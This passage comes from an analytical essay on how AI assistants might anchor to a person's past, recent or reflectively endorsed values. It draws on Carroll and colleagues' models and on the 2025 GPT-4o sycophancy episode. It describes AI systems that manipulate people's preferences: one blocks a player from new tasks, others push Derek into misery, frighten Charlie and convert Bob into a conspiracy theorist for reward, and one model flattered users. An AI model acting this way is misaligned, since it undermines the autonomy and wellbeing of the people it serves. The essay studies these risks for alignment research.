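Lock-in can also involve keeping people away from experiences that might change their minds. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues adapted, a player can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and doing either task makes her enjoy it more. She starts out enjoying only deliveries. If she puts a single onion in a pot, she will like both tasks equally and may deliver fewer soups. A robot that serves her original tastes therefore has a reason to block her way to the pot, even when her help there would raise the team's score. Similarly, an assistant with Mara's snapshot as its goal might discourage her from volunteering for a charity in case she came to care about it.

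In the other kind of failure, the AI pushes a person into a life he comes to hate. Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI could motivate him to, and if he becomes a poet he will hate it. His snapshot gives poetry a high score, so the best policy is to push him into it and keep encouraging him to stay. As a poet, he scores each step at −10. After twenty steps his total is −200 by his current standards, while the AI, using his old ones, counts every step as a success. The AI has also made him unable to bear the poetry he once longed to write, which moves him away from the values it is serving. Nothing in the objective limits how miserable he could become, and Carroll and colleagues note that it is easy to construct cases in which the later self's scores are arbitrarily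 low.

In a smaller example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he scores his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This outcome scores a perfect 0 by the snapshot. But the anxious Charlie, who now drinks two units and wants three, scores it at −5, which is worse than the −1 he would have had if the AI had left him alone.

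One could defend what the AI did to Derek by saying that he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, much as Parfit's donor wanted Venice saved whatever he later wanted. That defence has some force for a person who has thought hard about the downsides, but it doesn't apply to Charlie, who never asked to be frightened. His snapshot scores amounts of water but not changes in his own state of mind along the way.

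These results apply to assistants that take the snapshot as their goal. An assistant that used it only as a veto would not push Derek into poetry or frighten Charlie, but if Derek had become a poet on his own initiative, it might refuse to help him apply for another job. One that used it as an alarm would remind him of his old ambition, ask whether he was sure, and then help with the application, which seems about right.

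But an alarm that relies on a fixed snapshot becomes less useful as the snapshot ages. Mara changes her mind about four times a year, so if the tolerance is ten changes, the alarm first goes off after two and a half years and can go off at any time in the next seven and a half, whether or not anyone is manipulating her. The designer could widen the tolerance over time, but then the assistant would miss more and more manipulation.

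### Slower moral change

Lock-in could affect whole societies if most people used assistants that pulled them towards their old values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. It represents a person's values as a point, V, in a space with 60 dimensions, and the values best suited to current conditions as another point, E, which moves as conditions change. M is the assistant's estimate of the person's values. Two equations describe the simulation if we leave out the effects of friends and random exploration.

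- The person's values change at the rate α(M − V) + w(E − V). The first term is the assistant's pull towards its estimate, and the second is the person's own adaptation to the world.
- The assistant's estimate changes at the rate λ(V − M), so a small λ means that the assistant is slow to notice that the person has changed.

If conditions change at a steady rate, the person eventually follows them with a constant lag of (α + λ)/(λw) steps. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone whose assistant exerts no pull. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, the lag is 220 steps.

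In Tomašev and colleagues' model, assistants update their estimates, but setting λ to zero turns the estimate into a fixed snapshot. The person's values then move at w/(α + w) times the speed of the surrounding conditions, which is one third with the default settings, so the person falls further behind them indefinitely.

This is a good argument that anchoring slows change, but whether slower change is bad depends on where society is going. In the simulation, success means having values that fit current conditions, so every delay counts as a loss. A man might have recorded his values at 20 in a town where nobody thought women should run businesses. An assistant that kept pulling him back to that view would harm him and his daughters. If the town had instead been tolerant when he was 20 and had since turned against a minority, the pull would be welcome. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that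 resisting social change can be morally necessary, and they make no claim about which values people should have.

The pull in the simulation also comes from constant conversation with an assistant whose behaviour reflects the old values. An assistant that mentioned the snapshot only when Mara was about to do something drastic would presumably have a smaller α. But even a weak pull would slow changes in people's values, and if millions of people recorded their values in the same few years, the opinions of those years would influence later ones without anyone having intended it.

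### How good a measurement one snapshot is

All of this assumes that the snapshot captures what Mara valued at 30, which a single session of questions may not do. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people sometimes gave different answers to identical questions, especially hard ones that involved many trade-offs. The patients could differ in eight respects, such as their drinking, their dependants and the years of life they stood to gain. People who considered more of these features gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer to answer. Dividing savings between family and charity also involves many trade-offs, so Mara's snapshot will probably be least reliable for decisions like this one, which matter most.

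Repeating a question reduces random error in the snapshot. Suppose Mara has a settled view but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, with independent errors. If she answers on three separate days and the recorder keeps the majority answer, the chance of error falls to about 10%. With five days, it falls to about 6%. A good snapshot would therefore take a couple of weeks to record.

A fixed snapshot would work less well for someone whose views are still changing when it is taken. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate predictive model to each person's answers in one session and tested it on later sessions. For the 153 people with the least stable answers and decision rules, the models made more errors as the sessions went on, for three of the four starting sessions. These snapshots were going out of date within two weeks. The overall error rate for this group was also about 16 percentage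 points higher than for the 147 most stable people. The quality of a snapshot therefore depends heavily on the person, and a designer who tests the method only on people with settled opinions will overestimate how well it works.

Medicine has longer records, because doctors need to know whether patients still want what they once said they wanted. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Earlier reviews had found more stability, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their minds was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

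That pattern comes partly from how instability was measured. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if anything changed even once, so more questions gave each patient more chances to qualify, and a careless answer counted as much as a real change of mind. But the changes were also associated with patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis, so they were not all noise. In one study mentioned in the review, terminally ill patients were asked about their will to live every twelve hours, and it rose and fell with their condition. In another study, patients were asked about their goals twice in six years, and fewer than a quarter had changed them. Mara is healthy, so her wishes may be steadier than these patients' were, but a snapshot taken on a bad day could misrepresent her too.

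People are also poor judges of how long a snapshot of them will stay accurate. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in the past than they expected in the future. The study compared younger people's predictions with older people's memories, so part of the gap may come from people exaggerating how much they have changed. If the effect is real, though, Mara at 30 will agree too readily to a permanent record, because she expects to be much the same at 40.

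### Questions that Mara never answered at 30

Even a perfect snapshot covers only the questions somebody asked. By the time Mara is 40, one of her sister's children may be rich and another estranged from the family, and the cause she favours may not have existed when she was 30. To use the snapshot, an assistant has to work out what Mara would have said at 30 about these changes.

Doctors do something similar when they ask what an unconscious patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper on treatment decisions for children, separates this practice into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances and a moral claim that this decision is the right one. For a past self, the counterfactual question is ambiguous. It could mean what Mara would have said at 30 with only the knowledge she had then, or what she would have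 said at 30 if she had known everything that has happened since.

The second version is more useful, but it requires the assistant to update Mara's beliefs while leaving her values alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods for learning reward functions can't cleanly separate the two, and that they also pick up moods and biases. If Mara chose the children because she thought they would be poor, her snapshot may contain only a high score for giving them money, without her reason. An assistant would then keep trying to give money to a rich nephew.

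Written records are the simplest source, and they help if they include reasons, but they are scarce. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the medical and legal arguments, notes that most people never write an advance directive and that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. A long interview would record more of Mara's reasoning, but the interviewer can't ask about events nobody expects.

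The remaining possibility is to build a model of the earlier Mara and ask it questions. The medical version of this idea began with the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from what demographically similar people say they would want. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group rather than as someone with her own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded by proposing to adapt a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to the individual patient. The model could be trained on her emails, health records and answers to questionnaires.

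The first machine-learning predictor of this general kind used simpler methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right about 70.6% of the time, and all the models did better than the people's partners. This is encouraging for doctors, who often have nothing better than a partner's guess. But the study covered a single question with a limited range of answers, and the models predicted wishes people held at the time of the survey.

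A model of Mara at 30 would be much harder to check. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, concede that nobody can fully validate a prediction about what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Even if the patient recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Likewise, Mara at 40 can't reliably report what she would have said at 30 about a charity that didn't exist then. The people who make the snapshot can at least ask her extra questions at 30, withhold her answers from the model and see how well it predicts them. That would test whether the model could answer for her at 30, but not whether it could predict how her 30-year-old self would have responded to the news of the following decade.

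Researchers have run tests of this sort on *digital twins*, language models that are given a lot of information about a real person and then answer as that person. Early results looked impressive. According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), one project built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on a standard social survey. Relative accuracy compares the twin's accuracy with how accurately people reproduce their own earlier answers, so it partly allows for noise.

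Peng and colleagues then ran a broader test, comparing twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions with the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's, with 1 for a perfect match. They also measured correlation, which shows how well the twins predicted which people would answer higher or lower than others.

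| What the model had to work with | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 achieved by a model with no information about the person. The 500 answers barely improved on the accuracy achieved with demographic facts alone, although they improved the correlation somewhat. A twin of Mara might therefore give the answers of a typical woman of her age, education and politics, the outcome critics of the original medical predictor were trying to avoid.

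*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a later study that tested models on personality questionnaires, similarly reports that many of them stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. A model can do this and still have a low average error, because most people are fairly close to average. It will do worst for people with unusual values, who most need a record of their own. GPT-4 gave the most convincing individual answers in the study, though only for some traits.

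Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built digital twins of people who had taken part in a long survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied what they told the models about the date and the events of the time. The models usually recognised the date, but the information made little difference to their accuracy, which for one model stayed between 0.784 and 0.788. If telling a model that it is 2020 hardly changes how well it answers as someone in 2020, telling it to answer as the Mara of ten years ago may not work either.

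The twins were also more sensible than real people. In one vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse, but between 0.2 and 9.4% of twins did in five of the models Zhang and Ma tested. Mara's attachment to her sister's children might look like the kind of bias that such a model leaves out. Better models may improve on this. Zhang and Ma also found that twins did better when the background information was rich and relevant to the question, so a recorder who expects disputes about money should ask Mara at length about money and family rather than rely on a general personality test.

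For narrow questions, a simpler alternative is a small model fitted to the person's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's choices between kidney patients and asked them to predict others. The examples hardly helped, but a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted about 82% of the person's other choices correctly. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person, and the language models failed to use it. However, the small network can only compare kidney patients described by the same list of features. It could not answer a question about Mara's estranged nephew, whereas a language model will always produce an answer, even if it has little to do with her.

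This makes models of past selves better suited to finding evidence than to making decisions. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that supports its conclusion by citing an email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. His family can read the email and judge how much it matters. Mara could judge a letter she wrote at 30 about why she wanted to help the children in the same way, without having to trust the model's impression of her.

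### Deep values and views about changing one's mind

A defender of the snapshot can accept most of these criticisms and propose recording only deep values, such as loyalty to family or concern for strangers, and leaving out particular wishes. Deep values should last longer and apply to more situations, so the snapshot would go out of date more slowly and the assistant would have to guess less often about new questions.

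The medical evidence gives this proposal limited support. Murali and colleagues found that patients' broad goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain, were no more stable than their preferences about particular treatments. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people over 24 weeks, at least 80% gave stable ratings to five broad aims, including comfort, independence and support for those close to them. But most participants rated all five as important throughout, so this stability is unsurprising. Participants disagreed more about extending life, and only 61% rated its importance consistently. There is also less research on broad goals than on specific treatments. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of work on the last year of life, found only four studies of general goals.

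Those five aims show that a value can last because it is broad enough to rule out very little. If Mara's snapshot contains only "care for family" and "do good with money", supporting the children and supporting the cause both fit it, so the assistant has to decide how to balance them. But the snapshot was supposed to check the assistant's influence. Deep values might still help detect extreme changes, such as Mara coming to despise her family, but they would not settle what should happen to her savings.

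The other proposal is to record more, including what Mara thought at 30 about changing her mind. She might say she would welcome a change that came from friends, books or experience, but not one that came from a company that stood to gain. Carroll and colleagues suggest a formal version. In their model, a reward function captures a person's view of influence only indirectly, so they propose letting it also score transitions from one reward function to another. Charlie's snapshot could then include a large penalty for becoming anxious, which would have given the AI a reason not to frighten him. Derek's could include permission to stop if he came to hate poetry.

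This is the most promising form of the snapshot because it can treat the two versions of Mara's story differently. If friends and books changed her mind, the assistant should help her give to the cause, because she approved that kind of change in advance. She did not approve changes caused by the assistant. To apply the rule, the assistant needs a trustworthy record of how each of the forty changes came about, which the snapshot doesn't contain.

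Her views about changing her mind can also be wrong or go out of date. The young Russian regarded any loss of his socialist ideals as corruption, and a devout 20-year-old might say the same about losing her faith. A snapshot that made such a judgement permanent would lock her in more firmly than one that recorded only her beliefs, because it would treat any loss of those beliefs as illegitimate. If the end-of-history illusion also affects people's views about change, many of them will not take the question seriously when asked. An assistant could ask again later, when Mara has more experience of changing her mind, but then the snapshot would no longer be fixed.

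## A rolling window over the person's recent past

If an assistant asked Mara about her values again every few years, its record would stay closer to the person she has become. A rolling window updates the record continuously, so the reference point is an average of her values over the recent past.

### Length, weighting and tolerance

A designer has to choose three settings. The *length* is how far back the window reaches, and the *weighting* is how much older evidence counts relative to newer evidence within the window. The third setting is the tolerance, which works as it does for a snapshot.

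If a window covers the last L years and weights all its evidence evenly, the average piece of evidence is L/2 years old. If the person changes at a steady r changes a year, her present wishes are r × L/2 changes ahead of the reference point. Mara makes four changes a year, so a two-year window puts the reference point four changes behind her present wishes. A designer could also let evidence fade gradually. If its weight halves every year, the average age of the evidence is about 1.4 years, and the reference point is about six changes behind Mara's present wishes. Evidence more than ten years old makes up only about 0.1% of the total weight.

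A window of zero length contains only the present self, so there is never a gap and the assistant never asks a question, whatever the tolerance. A window covering a whole life changes more slowly as the person ages, because a new year is a fortieth of the record at 40 and an eightieth at 80. Someone who found religion at 60 would have to live to 120 before her new outlook outweighed the old one.

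### What averaging gains

The best argument for a window is that it smooths out moods. In an evenly weighted year, one bad day makes up less than 0.3% of the record, whereas a snapshot taken that day would reflect only that day. Averaging also removes much of the noise in people's answers to hard questions. Averaging works less well on lasting moods, since a six-month depression would fill half of a one-year window.

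A rolling window also reflects a person's growth, though with a delay. If a man recorded his values at 20, in a town where nobody thought women should run businesses, an AI using a fixed snapshot would still follow those values after he changed his mind. With a one-year window, the old view would drop out of the record a year after he abandoned it.

A rolling window also means that nobody has to decide which contact with AI came first, or choose among the snapshots of Mara at 17, 27 and 30, which recorded conflicting views about her money. The window also includes her recent views on things nobody could have asked her about at 30, such as her rich nephew.

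### Mara through three windows

The table shows how three evenly weighted windows would treat Mara's forty changes, if the record begins when she is 30.

| Window length | How far Mara is ahead of the reference point at 40 | With a tolerance of one change | With a tolerance of ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | About 0.2 changes | Never questions her | Never questions her |
| One year | 2 changes | Questions her from 30½ | Never questions her |
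| Ten years | 20 changes | Questions her from 30½ | Questions her from 35 |

The one-month window is useless here. The one-year window works only with a tolerance so tight that the assistant would have grounds to question her continuously for nine and a half years, even if friends and books had changed her mind. The ten-year window with a tolerance of ten is the most sensible of these, but it first prompts a question after five years, compared with two and a half for a fixed snapshot with the same tolerance.

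These figures count all her changes alike, but an assistant could look at the savings alone. If Mara first names the cause on her fortieth birthday, all three windows contain only her old wish that day, so each would prompt a question. If she then keeps to her new wish, it will make up half the record after two weeks, six months or five years, depending on the window. A window used as a veto would therefore act as a waiting period, and six months is not far from the three-month pause she might have arranged for herself. But if she had moved all her savings to the cause in forty steps of 2.5%, the one-year window would never have shown a gap of more than 5%, so a window can show little sign of a large change made in small steps.

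### What assistants remember in 2026

Commercial assistants already keep something like a rolling record of their users. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. The first version, from April 2024, stored separate notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. The notes tended to go stale. The 2026 version works in the background and draws on many conversations to keep its picture of the user current. For example, it rewrites a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore once the trip is over. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's measure of how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

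The weighting is partly public. *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, cites the company's help article as saying that recency and how often a user discusses a topic help determine which memories stay "top of mind". Frequency is awkward to reward if the worry is that the assistant influences the user, because an assistant that keeps returning to a subject will get its user to talk about it more.

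Users can also choose specific things for the system to keep. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories from information derived from past chats, which can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. If Mara had saved a note at 30 about her sister's children, it would have been a small fixed snapshot inside a rolling system, at least until she deleted it.

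Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the older version of Claude's memory rebuilt a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, while the current one saves topics during the conversation, so the next chat can use them. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as religious beliefs, politics and health. If a user allows them, Claude saves them only from then on. This protects privacy, but it leaves much of what people care about most out of Claude's memory.

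These companies' public documentation describes something like a length and a weighting for the window, but no tolerance. When new information conflicts with old, the system is supposed to adopt the new, and nothing prompts it to tell the user how much she has changed. Some researchers build the same assumption into their tests. One test in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants misuse what they remember, counts an answer as correct only if it follows the user's newer preference.

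An AI that favours recent text can still have an outdated picture of the person. When Li and colleagues replaced a simulated user's six-month history with only its most recent turns, every model they tested became less accurate. To infer a new preference that the user hasn't stated, a model needs the life event behind it and what the user said before, and the recent turns may contain neither.

### When each moment has its own judge

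A window can also be used to set the assistant's goal, and Carroll and colleagues analyse the limiting case of a zero-length window. Their *real-time reward* objective scores each step with the reward function the person has at that step. Under this objective, the AI should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, despite the appealing premise that the self who lives through a moment is the right one to judge it. The AI loses 100 points when Bob initially objects, but it soon recovers them. Over a year of daily steps, converting him earns 36,300 points and leaving him alone earns 3,650.

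Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. It covers people with two possible states, where some action by the AI moves them permanently from the first to the second. Suppose the best long-run average score per step that the AI can get from the changed person, by the changed person's standards, is higher than the best it can get from the unchanged person, by the unchanged person's standards. Then over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person, because any loss from making the change occurs once, however large it is, while the gain recurs at every step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the videos stop, but the arithmetic is the same.

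The result can occur even when both selves agree about what the AI should do. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she becomes a more generous judge and gives 25 points to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both selves would rather be left alone, yet over ten steps the AI earns 185 points by influencing her until the last step and 50 by doing what both selves prefer. A defender of real-time reward could say that she is better off as the more generous judge. That defence assumes that the two selves' points measure the same thing and that adding them up makes sense, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

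A longer window delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the AI scores each day with the average of Bob's reward functions over the past year. If it shows him the videos every day, the first year totals −100 points, because natural Bob's objections outweigh influenced Bob's approval in the first half of the year and are outweighed by it in the second. After that, every day earns 100. The total from showing the videos now overtakes the total from not showing them on day 407 instead of day 3, so the window protects Bob only from an AI that plans less than about thirteen months ahead.

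A better version lets the present self judge the whole future and has the AI replan at every step. Natural Bob is safe from this AI, since he would score every future day of videos at −100. The AI would still push Derek into becoming a poet, but it would stop encouraging him once he hated the life, which is a clear improvement on the fixed snapshot. However, if someone else had already converted Bob, the AI would keep him that way.

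### Retraining on recent feedback

When developers retrain a model on recent user ratings, they apply something like a rolling window to all their users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after releasing it.

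OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the terms used here, the window was too short. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this remedy will help with some kinds of influence but not others. Clickbait attracts users at first but later loses their trust, so a longer horizon discourages it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But Theorem 1 describes influence that becomes worthwhile only over a long horizon. A system judged on satisfaction over a year has more reason to make its users easier to satisfy than one judged on a single reply.

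Retraining can also give a recommender a long horizon that its developers didn't choose. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session will last. It doesn't plan ahead, but its developers keep retraining the predictions on sessions the recommender has shaped. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session. Real recommenders have changing audiences and extra rules for variety, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

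Regular retraining may not undo lock-in either, for the reason Carroll and colleagues give against relying on a retaken snapshot. While the videos still influence Bob, a record that he wants more of them is accurate, so there is no error for retraining to correct.

Suppose the developers ask Bob what he wants once a year, and in March he somehow recovers. Until they ask again, the AI still works for influenced Bob, and one step of videos is enough to convert him back. His recovery matters only if it coincides with the yearly question. Continuous updating helps only if the window is short, since one day of natural Bob's preferences hardly changes a one-year average. With a very short window, the AI would start serving natural Bob as soon as he recovered, but it would also have switched to serving influenced Bob on the first day after his conversion.

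### Whether the length is arbitrary

Nothing about Mara makes one year the right length, yet the length may determine whether the assistant questions her. This is a fair objection, but considering length and tolerance together partly answers it. Together they limit how fast someone can steadily change without being questioned. A one-year window with a tolerance of one change and a ten-year window with a tolerance of ten both prompt questions for anyone who keeps making more than two changes a year. They differ over sudden change, because the ten-year window would allow ten changes in a single week. A designer therefore has to decide how fast and how abruptly people may change before it is worth asking them about it. The exact limits will still be arbitrary, as speed limits on roads are, but people can debate them sensibly and choose different windows for different subjects, such as a month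 for food and several years for savings.

This reply works for an alarm, where a badly chosen length means Mara has an unnecessary conversation or misses a useful one. It is much less convincing when the window is used to set goals. Pettigrew's theory of choice assigns a weight to each of a person's selves and averages what they want. Carroll and colleagues object that if a person reassesses those weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. A rolling window reassesses them every day. An assistant might put Mara's savings into a trust for the children in spring, when her preferences within the window still favour them, and pay a lawyer to break the trust in autumn.

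### Conversion, bereavement and parenthood

The other serious objection is that a rolling window discounts sudden changes even when they are sincere. Suppose Mara has a daughter at 38 and within a week wants all her savings to go to the child. That week makes up less than 2% of a one-year window. If the assistant accepts a wish only once she has held it for half the window, it will keep questioning her until the baby is six months old.

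Philosophers call such events *transformative experiences* because they change what a person values in ways she could not fully foresee. Carroll and colleagues recount that Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted anyone can make such decisions rationally, because the decision changes the standards by which the person would judge it, and that L. A. Paul developed the point. If Mara at 37 could not know what she would value as a mother, her views from that time are poor evidence of what she should want now. Yet those views fill almost the entire rolling window, so the assistant has the strongest grounds for an alarm when the window is least informative.

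Less dramatic events can also change people's preferences quickly. In the study by Li and colleagues, preference ratings that changed because of planned new experiences moved by an average of 3.64 points on a seven-point scale, usually within about two weeks. An assistant that treated every such shift as a warning sign would often question people about harmless changes, such as a new hobby.

An out-of-date record can be painful after a bereavement. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a father whose automatic "Year in Review" video on Facebook was full of smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer. The video was in effect a one-year window, and it accurately reflected most of his year. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, concedes that Google's assistant Gemini can miss a divorce or a death in the family, and might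 suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. These systems were only meant to be helpful. An assistant that used such a record to question a widower's new wishes could do more harm.

A defender of windows can reply that some delay after a shock is often wise. Friends tell the newly bereaved not to sell the house straight away, and a window used as a veto would have a similar effect. That justifies a pause before an irreversible decision, but not months of questions about whether a mother really wants to provide for her child.

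Designers could instead restart the window when something important happens. When Mara told the assistant about her daughter, it would discard her earlier views about who should inherit. This works well for births and deaths, which leave official records and have fairly predictable effects on what people want. It works badly for conversions, because nobody can certify one and a manipulator may have caused it. If the assistant itself had introduced Mara to a movement she then joined, restarting the window would erase the evidence of what she valued beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to restart it only for the wishes the event obviously concerns. The birth would then explain Mara's wish to provide for her daughter, but the assistant would still ask about a sudden wish to give the money to its maker's favourite cause.

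## The last state the person endorsed on reflection

A rolling window can take months to register a sudden change, even if the person has thought hard about it and is sure. The last endorsed state can change in a day, because a value counts once the person has approved it on reflection, however new it is. If Mara reviews her values a month after her daughter's birth and approves leaving everything to the child, the assistant can immediately stop questioning that wish.

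Between reviews, the record goes out of date, just as a fixed snapshot does. Mara held her last review at 35, and she may keep putting off the next one, as people do with wills. A review can also end without her approving a new set of values. At 38, Mara might decide that she no longer stands by what she approved at 35, but not know what to replace it with. If the AI followed the rule literally, it would keep holding her to values she has just rejected, so a designer should let her mark a question as open.

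### Approving of one's own desires

The idea that a desire has special standing when the person approves of it comes mostly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or act on certain desires. Two addicts may crave the same drug equally, but one hates the craving and wants to stop acting on it, while the other is glad of it. Frankfurt thinks the craving moves the first addict against his will, but the second has made it his own. By this test, Mara's wish to support the cause is her own if she wants it to guide what she does.

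Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If a desire needs approval from a higher level before it counts as the person's own, the approving desire seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself so decisively to a desire that no further question arises for her. Such a commitment explains why people stop reflecting, but Mara could commit herself just as decisively if the assistant had manipulated her.

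A designer therefore has to state the conditions under which approval counts. The main candidates are these.

- *Information.* Mara should know the relevant facts, such as how the cause spends its money. *Constructive Alignment* includes a requirement of this kind: an AI system should not be expected to increase the errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It covers factual errors only, and leaves moral disagreements alone.
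- *Time.* Her approval should outlast a mood. Hunger and arousal change what people find desirable, and people who plan to wait for a larger reward often change their minds when a smaller one is within reach.
- *Absence of pressure.* She should be able to say no without a penalty, and nobody who gains from her answer should take part. For Mara, that excludes the assistant and its maker.
- *Knowledge of how the value arose.* She should know who first suggested it, what they stood to gain, and which of her experiences made it attractive.

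It may be impossible to meet all of these conditions at once. If Mara has done all her reading about charities through the assistant for ten years, she must either review her wish with poor information or get help from the adviser whose influence she is trying to check.

### Christman's test and Mele's brainwashers

John Christman has done the most to develop the last condition. *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it. In later versions of the test, a value is not fully her own if she would feel alienated from it after considering how she came to hold it. Alienation here is stronger than mild regret: she would want to repudiate the value and would experience it as imposed on her. Christman also requires that nothing has distorted the reflection itself.

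Most people could only guess at the history of their values, but an assistant's logs might record much of Mara's. Suppose they show that the assistant mentioned the cause first and raised it again in thirty of the forty conversations over which she changed her mind. She might feel used and go back to her old wish, or she might say that the arguments were good and it doesn't matter who made them. By Christman's test her reaction matters a great deal, so somebody other than the assistant should prepare the summary of the logs that she reads.

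A case in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) challenges any test that relies on the person's reaction. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Their dean wants Beth to produce more and hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight without her knowledge. When Beth reflects on her life, she finds that her values fully support long days of philosophy, and she approves of them. Ann developed the same values through years of her own choices. Mele concludes that Beth, unlike Ann, is not autonomous in this part of her life, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mind and left her with values she cannot in practice give up.

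An interviewer who asked both women about their present values would get the same answers. Telling Beth about the brainwashers might help tell them apart, since she could well be horrified, but competent brainwashers would also have made her grateful for what they did. Christman could reply that her gratitude does not count because the distortion produced it. This seems right, but it means we must know about the distortion before we can decide whether to trust her reaction, and by then we hardly need her reaction.

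Mara's situation is less extreme. If the assistant changed only her views about charity, she can still judge what happened by her other values, such as a dislike of salesmen. Christman's test should therefore work better for partial manipulation than for total manipulation, and better after two years with an assistant than after ten.

### Three ways to come to love jazz

Another approach is to judge the process directly, whatever the person thinks of it afterwards. Ammann (2023) begins *1. Premise one* with the claim that human values are malleable. The post is part of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, whose main thesis is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. "Legitimate" here refers to the process, as it often does in politics, where an elected government can be legitimate and bad. Judging the new values themselves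 would require a standard, and the old and new values provide different ones.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely until he learns to appreciate it. He could have stopped at any point. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

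The proposed test is how far the person directed the process, and how far they could still slow, stop or reverse it. Daniel does well on both counts and Elsa does badly. Finley falls in between, because nobody coerced Finley, but the exposure was passive, the system served the company's interests, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees.

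This test handles Elsa better than endorsement does, since at the end she may approve of her love of jazz as warmly as Daniel approves of his. It is less helpful for Mara. She chose every conversation and could have ended any of them, so technically she could always have changed course. But people change course only when they notice they have drifted, and slow manipulation works by keeping them from noticing. A designer who adopts the test for assistants should ask whether the person had a realistic chance of seeing where the changes were leading.

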